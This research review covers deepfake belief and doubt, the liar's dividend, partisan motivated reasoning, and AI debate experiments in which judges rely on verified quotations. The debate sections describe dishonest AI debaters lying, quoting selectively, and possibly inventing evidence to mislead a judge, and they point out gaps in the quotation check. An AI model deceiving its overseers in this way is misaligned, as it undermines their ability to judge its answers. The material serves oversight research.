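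This is weaker evidence of general doubt than Ternovski and colleagues found. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's bias, c, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each person supplied eight ratings, but the analysis behind the odds ratio treats all of the roughly 7,200 ratings as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is. But most participants who had seen the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

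Seeing AI videos may have a similar effect to hearing about them. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants realistic AI-generated videos, labelled as such, and showed the rest videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had first seen AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgements. Because all the later videos were real, the study could measure doubt about genuine material but not whether the same people would also have become better at spotting fakes.

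### The liar's dividend

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how the liar's dividend, the gain from calling genuine evidence fake, could work at the International Criminal Court. A commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order could say somebody had cloned his voice. Even if the judges didn't believe him, the claim could help him by delaying the trial and forcing an expensive dispute between experts.

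Politicians who falsely call real evidence fake need to persuade voters rather than delay a court. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel reviewed the evidence on whether such lies work and found only one earlier series of experiments. In that series, a US team ran five studies in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults in total. The team used real scandals in which four former politicians had made offensive remarks. Participants read about a scandal or, in some conditions of two of the studies, watched it on video. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another accused the politician's opponents of a smear.

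When participants had only read about the scandal, both replies raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence, a small to medium effect. In the first study, 44% of participants opposed a politician who said nothing, while 32% to 34% opposed one who claimed the story was fake. The lie also helped the politician among supporters of the other party.

The reply mostly failed against video. The American team tested two versions of it in two studies and found an effect in only one of the four tests, for the version that accused opponents, in November 2022. This fits the theory about evidence that people can fabricate, since a written report was still much easier to invent in 2021 than a convincing video.

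The gain in support did not always come from doubt about the evidence. In most of the studies, calling the story fake had no significant effect on whether people believed it, even when it made the politician more popular. In the last study, which used a more precise question about whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. The team also found no significant difference in support between the reply about uncertainty and a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Politicians have always been able to deny things, and the existence of deepfakes may not have made denial much more rewarding. In another study, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the small gain in support.

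Grohmann and colleagues did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

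Participants rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. They rated Comey's at 4.07 and 3.01. The effect was about one standard deviation, roughly five times the American team's effect for written scandals. The deepfake claim also made participants more likely to think someone had manipulated the clip.

The two sets of results may differ because the researchers compared the lie with different responses. The American team compared it with silence whenever they used video, but Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. The gap in ratings might therefore come as much from harm done by the apology as from any benefit of the lie. Consistent with this, Grohmann and colleagues estimated that the lie improved leadership ratings by 1.22 points compared with the apology, but that only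 0.20 of this came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. The 0.20 figure is rough because it relies on a correlation between the two ratings.

The apology probably isn't the whole explanation. For written scandals, the American team also compared the false reply about uncertainty with an apology, and the false reply's advantage was only 0.10 standard deviations. But an apology may help a politician who said something offensive more than one who turned up drunk to work, especially if people are asked about leadership ability.

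The studies also differed in how familiar the clips were. Participants in the American studies found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe information more when they have encountered it before. Grohmann and colleagues chose foreign politicians partly to avoid this, but this meant that their participants, most of them students, could not vote for either politician and had little reason to care which story was true. Their experiment also took place more than a year after the last American study, when people had more reason to think that anyone could fake a video.

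Doubt seems to have been high even before any politician lied. Participants who had just read Phelan's apology rated the chance that the video was manipulated at 4.09 on average, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. They were unsure whether a genuine video was real, even though the man in it had apologized. The question itself may have made them suspicious. Still, a liar would not need to create much more doubt in a group like this.

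### Believing a known fake

Other experiments have found that people can be too trusting rather than too sceptical. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told people outright that a video was fake and then measured whether it still affected their opinions.

In their first experiment, 175 Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local official. Some then saw a warning that their video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The deepfake showed Carter, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, admitting that he took a bribe. The others saw no warning and watched a control version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

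The average guilt rating was 0.87 among people who saw the deepfake with its warning, compared with −0.40 in the control group, which never heard the fake confession. People who disregarded the confession would have had no more reason than the control group to think Carter guilty. Of the 75 people who saw the warning, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake, but their average rating was also 0.87, and more than half of them cited what Carter said in the video as a reason to think he was guilty.

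In a second experiment, with 275 people, the average guilt rating was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with a warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the fake confession's effect. The pattern was much the same in a third experiment, in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

Some of the remaining influence could be rational. Clark and Lewandowsky appear to have counted people as accepting the warning even if they answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession is probably fake should still give it a little weight.

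The fictional setting is a more awkward problem. Carter does not exist, and participants were judging him from a video that was fake within the story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as film viewers accept what they see a character do. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but accept that they cannot rule it out. Some evidence comes from outside such fictional cases. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, who tracked voters' reactions during an election cycle and found that deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake.

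The second experiment also included a general warning that deepfakes exist, which did not mention the video. It had no significant effect on whether people called the video a deepfake, but it changed their verdicts. The average guilt rating fell from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake, and from 2.18 to 1.49 for a real recording of the same confession. People can apparently give evidence less weight without deciding that it is fake, so researchers who only survey people about whether evidence is fake may miss some of the doubt.

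The warnings did not have significantly different effects on the two videos, and each group contained only about 40 people, so the larger fall for the deepfake is weak evidence of discernment. Clark and Lewandowsky also told some participants, falsely, that the real recording was a deepfake. Its average guilt rating fell to 1.29, so the false claim reduced the recording's influence but did not eliminate it.

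Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the basic finding with much larger samples. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no clip. Some viewers first saw a warning that the clip was a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

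Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less believable. In the first experiment, they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to trust the Indian accent less. Participants instead found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, perhaps because odd features of an artificial voice are easier to notice in a familiar accent.

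In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The bad reputation made people less convinced of the politician's guilt, but the warning made more difference when the witness seemed respectable. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the clip's effect.

The effect of the witness's reputation is strange, because she never said any of what the fake shows her saying. One explanation Spearing and colleagues consider is that people want a complete account of what happened. The accident had a victim and a missing driver, and the deepfake supplied a name. Without the deepfake, participants had no other name to put in its place, so some kept using it. As in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, some of this may be reasonable, because information that is "likely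 to be false" could still be true.

### Without a warning

Most of these experiments alerted participants to fakes, either with a warning beforehand or a question afterwards. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested how often people become suspicious without such prompts. Their five main experiments, with 2,215 participants in total, used real and fabricated speeches, mostly by Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

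In one of them, 200 people saw ten of these speeches as text, sound or video, and simply wrote down what came to mind. They expressed suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones, which shows some discernment. With written transcripts, they rarely suspected that the text was made up, whether the speech was invented (7%) or real (5%).

People weren't much better with text when Groh and colleagues asked them directly whether a speech was fabricated. In one experiment, participants knew that half of the speeches were fake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right about 57% of the transcripts and 86% of the videos with sound. This advantage for video may not last, because participants in another experiment identified 83% of the deepfakes that used an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a computer-generated voice, and the technology has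 improved since 2023.

People can become less sure of their judgement while still believing a fake image. *Is this real?* found that people leaned towards believing deepfake images and had little confidence in their answers, although they did better than an algorithm at spotting deepfake videos. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, 292 people in Britain were more likely to accept AI-generated images that looked realistic, but were less confident about those decisions.

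Groh and colleagues also tested whether people adjust to the actual number of fakes. They showed each of 1,006 participants 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fake. The participants didn't know the proportion or learn whether their answers were right. The proportion of fakes had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

The share of fakes did affect the kinds of mistakes people made, but in the opposite direction to what Bayes' rule recommends. Participants who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on the real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on the fake ones. They were less inclined to call a speech fake, even though they had far more reason to, possibly because people expect a fairly even mix and call only the least convincing items fake. When nearly everything is fake, a mediocre fake can then pass as real.

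The rate of fabrication may still affect people's judgements. Groh and colleagues varied the true rate without telling anyone, whereas a warning changes the rate people believe. Reminders of fakes seem to affect people's estimates of that rate much more than the number of fakes they see. Another result from the experiment on unprompted reactions supports this. Participants who first saw an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses changed shape, were then 6.3 points more likely to voice suspicion about real speeches. The increase for fake speeches was 7.4 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

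### How far people discount what they cannot check

People therefore discount what they cannot verify mainly when something has made them think about fakes. Even then, most people keep some trust in the evidence. After reading Ternovski and colleagues' warning, 65% of participants did not call the Romney clip a deepfake, although many of them were undecided. People also tend to discount real and fake evidence alike. In the experiments that measured both, general warnings about deepfakes did not clearly improve people's ability to tell them apart.

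The claim fails when nothing prompts suspicion, especially with text, which most people take at face value. It also fails when people know an item is fake but still let it influence them. The same person can doubt a genuine recording because deepfakes exist, then rely on a fake confession because it is the only account of events available.

People can be right to reject a fake but do so for the wrong reason. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied responses to a fake recording in which Sudan's army chief appeared to order an attack on civilians. Most people distrusted it, but mainly because it clashed with their political views. They would have rejected a genuine recording with the same content for the same reason.

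A judge in an AI debate would usually be reading text, where people are least likely to suspect fabrication and least able to detect it. But the judge would also hear from a well-informed opponent who could point out fakes, which nobody in these experiments did. An accusation of forgery that the judge cannot check may still act like the false warning about John Carter's real confession, and weaken good evidence along with bad.

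## Does partisanship decide when the evidence is in doubt?

When people can't tell whether a recording is genuine, they can judge it by whether it fits their opinion of the person in it. In politics, that opinion often depends on party. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that Americans often rejected genuine videos of scandals in their own party.

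Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments conducted with 5,724 people in autumn 2020. In the first, participants scrolled through a feed of real news stories. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate for that year's Democratic presidential nomination. A deepfake video of the scandal fooled 42% of the people who saw it, about the same as a fake audio clip (44%) or a written version (42%).

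In the second experiment, the same people watched eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. One real video was leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a post-election deal. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. People also doubted real footage that made the other side look good. Only 58% of Democrats accepted a clip of Donald Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, compared with 81% of Republicans.

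Nieman Lab reported another example from an early version of the paper. In a real clip, Trump called Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, "Tim Apple". 87% of Democrats believed the clip was real, but only 51% of Republicans did.

Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at spotting the deepfakes in this second experiment. The content of a fake mattered much more than the viewer's party. A fake in which Trump announced his resignation was spotted by 89% of people, but only 21% spotted one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan.

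People judge political photographs in a similar way. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, a preregistered experiment, 1,800 participants judged images from a pool of forty that had circulated on social media. Half were AI-generated and half were authentic, and each half had equal numbers of images favouring Democrats and Republicans. Participants labelled 58.8% of the images as AI-generated. They were right about 81.8% of the AI images but only 64.1% of the authentic photographs. They often mistook authentic photographs for AI-generated ones when the photographs conflicted with their political views.

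These participants could tell real images from fake ones. Their answers correspond to a d′ of about 1.3, far above the 0.15 that Tulin and colleagues measured for news items, yet they still leaned towards answering "fake". Those who knew more about generative AI were better mainly at spotting AI images. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better at identifying both AI and real images.

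### Bias or inference?

A fair-minded viewer could reject a real video because it looks bad for their party, even though doing so may seem prejudiced. A genuine recording of Obama can exist only if he said the words, while a forger could make him appear to say anything. Suppose two viewers think fakes are equally common, but the second considers Obama only a quarter as likely as the first does to make the offer in the clip. The second viewer should then give the clip a quarter of the first viewer's odds of being genuine. If the first puts the probability at 50%, the second should put it at 20%.

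Those numbers match the figures for Republicans and Democrats, although the figures are shares of people, not probabilities that anyone stated. A fourfold difference of opinion about Obama is plausible, so a gap this large could arise without any bias.

But the same reasoning, or a simple dislike of bad news about one's own party, should also make partisans disagree about fake scandals, so neither explains why the parties did equally well on the deepfakes. Familiarity might. Participants could have seen the real clips before, and Republicans may have been more likely to remember the one that embarrassed Obama, but nobody could remember a deepfake that the researchers had just made. Barari and colleagues note that news outlets on both sides had covered the real events, which should have reduced differences in familiarity. In the early version of the paper, they also reported that Republicans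 were more likely than Democrats to believe the fake Warren scandal, so party did sometimes affect belief in fakes.

Nieman Lab suggests that some viewers used "fake" to mean misleading. A Democrat might have known that Trump really gave the speech about COVID-19 but called it fake because they thought it misrepresented his record.

### How the same evidence can push people apart

People can even disagree more after seeing the same evidence, without any mistake in their reasoning. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes that Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

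The same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions only if something besides the disputed claim affects what the evidence means, such as who is playing white. If they agree on how probable the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' rule moves them in the same direction, however far apart they start. Suspicion of fabrication can lead them to disagree about these probabilities, because they may differ about which side is more likely to fake evidence.

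Jern and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, both groups held their original views more strongly. Many psychologists have treated this as a clear case of irrationality.

Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime and an 80% chance that most experts disagree with her. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters crime, and that most experts probably believe it does. Both assume that each study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if the experts are right, but is equally likely to go either way if they are wrong, because the experts' biases affect the research.

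On these assumptions, two studies will contradict each other 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18% if they are right. The conflict is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts are against her, so her probability rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob reasons the same way, and his falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment cannot rule out that the participants reasoned like this.

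In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst objects that such models cannot explain polarisation that people can predict. Alice cannot expect the studies to strengthen her view before she reads them, because if she did, she should already be more confident. If both found deterrence, she would move to 0.96, and if both found none, she would fall to 0.54. Her possible conclusions, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average exactly 0.80, her current confidence.

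Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* points to how people sort themselves into like-minded neighbourhoods, professions and social circles. Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) explains lasting disagreement as the result of a small bias in people's reasoning. In the model, people follow a long series of issues in the news and never learn the true answer to any of them. They judge how accurate each source is by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. They know that their reasoning is unreliable, but not that it also leans slightly towards one party.

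A simplified version of the calculation shows how much partisanship can distort a reader's trust in sources. Suppose she knows little about most issues, so her conclusions have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. Suppose they also have a correlation of 0.05 with her party's position. A perfectly accurate source will have a correlation of 0.1 with her conclusions. A source that knows nothing about the truth and repeats the party line will have a correlation of 0.05 with them, so she will judge it half as accurate as the perfect source.

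If her conclusions had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the same bias would make the worthless source seem only a tenth as accurate as the perfect one. A small bias therefore does most harm to people who know least. In the full model, they can come to trust an unreliable source on their own side more than an accurate neutral one, and become overconfident in their own judgement. Reading sources from both sides doesn't necessarily help, because people still use the same biased reasoning to decide which to believe.

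### Isolating the motive

Motivated reasoning means trusting evidence more when its conclusion is welcome, beyond what prior beliefs would justify. These models leave it out, because nobody in them wants a particular answer to be true. Its effects are hard to tell apart from those of prior beliefs, because people often already believe what they would like to believe. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) separated the two by sending people messages that carried no information about whether the source was honest.

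One of his questions was about the murder rate under Obama. Participants read that it was 54 per million in 2008 and had to estimate it for 2016. Thaler expected Republicans to prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one. Each question had four steps:

1. The participant gives a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. The computer randomly picks one of two sources, True News, which always tells the truth, or Fake News, which always lies.
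3. The source states whether the correct answer is higher or lower than the guess, without revealing which source it is.
4. The participant estimates the probability that the message came from True News.

Both the guess and the estimate could increase the participant's chance of winning a $10 bonus, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

Suppose a participant guesses 60, and the message says that the answer is higher. The participant thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is above 60, in which case True News would send this message, and a 50% chance that it is below 60, in which case Fake News would. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives the participant no evidence about whether it came from True News or Fake News. This is true however strongly the participant believes that crime rose under Obama, because the guess already takes that belief into account.

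Thaler nevertheless found that the 897 participants who preferred one party to the other trusted messages more when they suited that party. On nine political topics, including crime, guns and climate change, participants thought these messages were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't suit their party. Their trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap was larger among strong partisans than among moderates, and Thaler found similar results in a new sample a year later.

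They also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. This makes sense if wishful thinking had already affected their guesses. If a Republican's guess for the murder rate is too high, True News will report that the answer is lower, while Fake News will report that it is even higher, which the Republican would rather hear. On neutral questions, people did not trust Fake News more.

The argument depends on people's first guesses being the midpoints of their real beliefs. If the guesses leaned less towards their party's view than their real beliefs did, and the second screen made people think again, the same pattern could appear without motivated reasoning. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about welcome messages than unwelcome ones, but he could not completely rule out this explanation.

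A 9-point gap is modest, but it could matter a lot when the evidence is weak. Average trust rose from roughly 53% for unwelcome messages to 62% for welcome ones, which multiplies the odds by about 1.45. If motives distort other judgements by a similar amount, they would have little effect on a verdict that rests on a verified quotation with a likelihood ratio of 8. But in the earlier worked example, that ratio fell to 1.08 when 90% of debaters without evidence faked it, so what the judge wanted to believe could affect the verdict more than the evidence.

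Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, created new sides, whereas Thaler's participants already belonged to one. They gave Americans a sham personality test and told them that the results put them on Team Spain or Team Greece. The assignment was actually random, so the teams should not have differed in what they knew. Participants then judged whether statements about the two countries were true. One example, given in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, was that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

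Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants needed less convincing to accept a statement that favoured their team. Different news diets cannot explain this, because participants had not spent years reading news that favoured their team. This is good evidence that loyalty alone can change what people accept. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans comes from loyalty, because real partisans differ in knowledge as well as loyalty.

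### The case for priors

Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, doubt that political motives are the main reason people fall for false news. Their review found that people believe stories favouring their own side more than stories favouring the other side, but are also better at telling true from false among their own side's stories. If party loyalty overrode their judgement, they should be worse at this. Poor judgement was associated with a lack of careful thought and relevant knowledge, and with relying on cues such as how familiar a story seemed.

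People more readily believe news that suits their politics, but prior beliefs could be responsible, according to the account of the research in Nautilus' *Don't Give Up on Facts* (2022). Someone who reasons correctly from a false prior belief will still reject some true stories.

Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* reports, by contrast, that whether news suited people's politics mattered more than whether it was true, and that this bias appeared across political and educational groups. But even a very large partisan effect would not show that motives cause it, because different prior beliefs would also lead Democrats and Republicans to accept different stories.

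In one experiment, people discounted good advice from the other party because they sincerely misjudged its quality. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, asked 3,206 Americans to rate the accuracy of non-political headlines, such as a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. Participants then saw another person's rating, learned whether that person had voted for Trump or Biden, and could revise their own rating. The other person's rating always matched the average from professional fact-checkers.

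Democrats followed the advice less when it came from a Republican, while Republicans followed advice from either party about equally. Democrats wrongly believed that members of their own party were better at the task, and they changed their minds substantially when they saw results suggesting that Republicans were good at it. Raising the maximum bonus for an accurate final rating from one cent to $10 made no significant difference, although it should have led Democrats to follow Republican advice more if they had merely disliked agreeing with Republicans.

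Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by changing the order in which people received information. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion whatever order the information came in. But someone who wants their party to be right might dismiss an argument against a policy if they already know that their party supports it. In that case, a party's endorsement should have more effect when people see it before the argument than after.

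In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot measures, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as backed by either one. Participants who saw their own party endorse a measure were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who saw the other party endorse it. Seeing an argument in favour rather than one against made a difference of only about 5 points. But showing the endorsement first rather than last made no significant difference. People may simply have treated their party's opinion as good evidence about the policy.

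In a second study with about the same number of people, Little and Nunnari told participants nothing about the parties' positions. Each person had to write an argument for or against a measure and earned a bonus if it was more persuasive than somebody else's. When people learned their side only after reading the background information, those arguing in favour ended up 7.1 points more supportive than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was 11.8 points. Knowing which side they had to defend seems to have changed how people took in the information.

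Thaler's participants did not have to argue for anything, yet they still favoured messages they wanted to hear. The choice of topics may explain this. Thaler asked about subjects that already divided the parties, such as immigration and gun control, while Little and Nunnari needed measures without a fixed party position. People may care which answer is right about the murder rate under Obama, but not about ranked-choice voting. Little and Nunnari's test would also not detect a motive that had shaped people's opinions before the study began.

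Partisanship can therefore decide a verdict when evidence is weak, but this does not usually require people to reject evidence they know is good. Much of the partisan gap in judgments of real videos could come from differences in what people expect of politicians and how much they trust sources. Motives widen the gap, especially when people care about the subject or have a side to defend.

### Judges without a party

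A person judging whether a proof is correct or an AI system's code is safe usually has no party line to follow, but they still have expectations about the answer and about whom to trust. Zhang and Rand's participants rated headlines about topics such as diets, and a mistaken belief about who was competent was enough to make them discount good advice.

Gentzkow and colleagues' model is especially relevant to non-expert judges. Someone who rarely learns the correct answer can assess an adviser mainly by checking whether the advice fits their own reasoning. When that reasoning is weak, a slight lean towards one kind of answer can strongly affect whom they trust. The lean could be towards a familiar method or a simple explanation as easily as towards a political party. Zhang and Rand's results suggest that telling people how accurate an adviser has been can correct mistaken trust, at least on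 questions where somebody knows the answer.

It would also help if judges knew the limits of their own knowledge. Bertram Gawronski, a psychologist who worked on the Spain and Greece experiments, had earlier studied why people more readily accept claims that match their beliefs. According to PsyPost, those studies pointed to overconfidence and a failure to recognise gaps in one's own knowledge. A judge in a technical field can easily have both problems without caring about politics.

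Technical judges can have motives too. Thaler's participants put more trust in messages saying that they had outperformed other people, which has nothing to do with party. An engineer might likewise be pleased to hear that a system they built is safe, and examine the evidence for that answer less closely. But judging a debate is closer to Little and Nunnari's first study, where people only evaluated a proposal, than to their second, where people had to defend one. A researcher who has published a paper defending one of the debate's two answers would be more like the people in the second study.

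## How much do debate experiments depend on evidence the judge can check?

People who doubt a political video usually have nothing to compare it with. In the best-known debate experiments, by contrast, software showed the judges which quotations came from the source. The researchers rarely removed this help, so it is hard to know how well the judges would have done without it.

### From skimming the text to certified quotations

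In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates on QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions about long passages. Human debaters argued for opposing answers and could reply to each other at most once, and the judge could look at the passage for 90 seconds. The debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges learned more by skimming the passage than from the debaters, and so paid the arguments little attention, though 90 seconds might be enough to look up a quotation or two. The debaters also had less reason to be careful, because nobody could challenge their final statements.

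Michael and colleagues used questions from the same set, but their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted and could prolong the debate for as long as they had doubts. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the debating website highlighted to show that the words were in the story. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges still reached the 84% accuracy described earlier, compared with 74% in consultancy.

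Consultants gave their judges more certified text than debaters did. They quoted 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, and consultancies also lasted longer, so their judges saw 5.8% of the story. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. The quotations in these cases were genuine but left out that evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have supplied.

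Certified quotations may also have discouraged debaters from lying in the rest of their text. The quotations help an opponent expose a lie, and judges usually ruled against a debater whose lie was obvious, although Michael and colleagues had not told them to. This sometimes hurt the honest side, since 8% of the mistaken verdicts involved an honest debater who was caught saying something false.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. The AI debaters had the same quotation feature but quoted only 127 new characters per round, and 35% of what they quoted had already been shown, compared with 3% for human debaters. Perhaps debate stopped helping because so little checked evidence reached the judge. But GPT-4 was also poor at answering its opponent and at lying. When it acted as a consultant,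 judges were wrong less often if it defended the wrong answer than if it defended the right one.

### What a quotation check can and cannot catch

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters, using a stricter version of the same idea. Their system handled each quotation as follows:

1. The debater puts markers around any words it says come from the story.
2. The software removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
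3. It searches the story for exactly that sequence of words.
4. If it finds the sequence, it labels the quotation verified. If not, it labels it unverified. It ignores anything outside the markers.
5. The judge reads the labelled argument, with instructions to trust only verified quotations.

The debaters also saw the labels from the next round onwards. Their instructions encouraged them to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotations.

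As the Tangier debate showed, a verified quotation can still mislead, because the software cannot identify who is speaking. It also cannot detect when a quotation leaves out words that change its meaning. If a story contains the line "I never believed that the captain stole the map", a debater could quote "the captain stole the map" and the software would verify it. The software ignores punctuation, so it would also verify a question quoted as a statement. It does not check whether the next paragraph contradicts the passage.

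The check can also be too strict. If an honest debater miscopies one word or joins two real sentences with an ellipsis, the quotation gets the same label as an invented one.

With this system, human judges picked the correct answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 76% of the time when judging debates, 54% when judging consultancies, and 48% when it saw only the question and answers.

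In a survey during the project, 13 of 16 human judges said they mostly relied on quotations to decide. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason (67% of cases) was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In 26% of cases, quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer, which left the honest debater in a weak position.

The check also affected how the debaters argued. To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one rated most convincing by another model, which saw the verified and unverified labels but not the story. Debaters strengthened this way used more verified quotations on average, while weaker debaters were more likely to use fake ones. The paper's main result is that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This may be partly because the labels made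 real quotations an effective way to persuade.

But the labels alone were not enough to protect judges from a single speaker. Consultants used the same system, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The opponent therefore also contributed to judges' accuracy in debate.

### What happened when researchers weakened the check

Khan and colleagues' appendices describe two experiments with AI judges that removed or altered the check. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo judged debates and consultancies with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Accuracy was lower with arguments only than with both, in debates as well as consultancies. Khan and colleagues explain that experts defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest with quotations only.

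This is direct evidence that an AI judge does worse when it has nothing to check. But the arguments-only condition removed both real quotations and any safeguard against fake ones. A judge who sees plenty of quotations but cannot tell which are real is in a different position, because it may be misled by a fake or may learn to discount everything, as in the earlier calculations.

In the second experiment, Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and changed only the labels, either removing the quotation markers or relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified. With their first set of instructions, the AI judge was about equally accurate however the quotations were labelled. It believed an unverified quotation as readily as a verified one, like the judge in the earlier example who assumes that nobody fakes.

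They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more clearly and tell the judge to pay attention to them. Accuracy was then high when the dishonest debater's quotations carried the unverified label, and low when the honest debater's did. The new instructions worked, but they made the judge depend on the labels being right. An honest debater could lose with a genuine quotation because the system had wrongly marked it as missing from the story. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants reacted similarly when they were falsely warned that a real confession was a deepfake.

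No debater in this second experiment invented evidence in response to the missing labels. Neither experiment tests what happens when debaters know that the judge cannot check their quotations and the judge knows that they know. Neither used human judges, who might be more suspicious than GPT-4 Turbo or might notice a strange phrase in an invented passage.

The most encouraging results with human judges, 84% and 88%, therefore come from debates in which nobody could present an invented passage as a verified part of the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who had not read the original could not detect this. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that somebody can verify, such as trusted sources, data or simulator output.

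This warning doesn't account for the opponent, who has read the story and can object. The consultancy results show that an opponent helps when quotations are verified, but not how much an opponent could help when quotations are unverified.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Debate can easily help a judge who hasn't read the story, because the judge learns something about it even from a poor debate. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped much less when nothing was hidden. In earlier work with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate beat ordinary prompting methods on only one of ten standard question sets. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from hearing GPT-4 debate.

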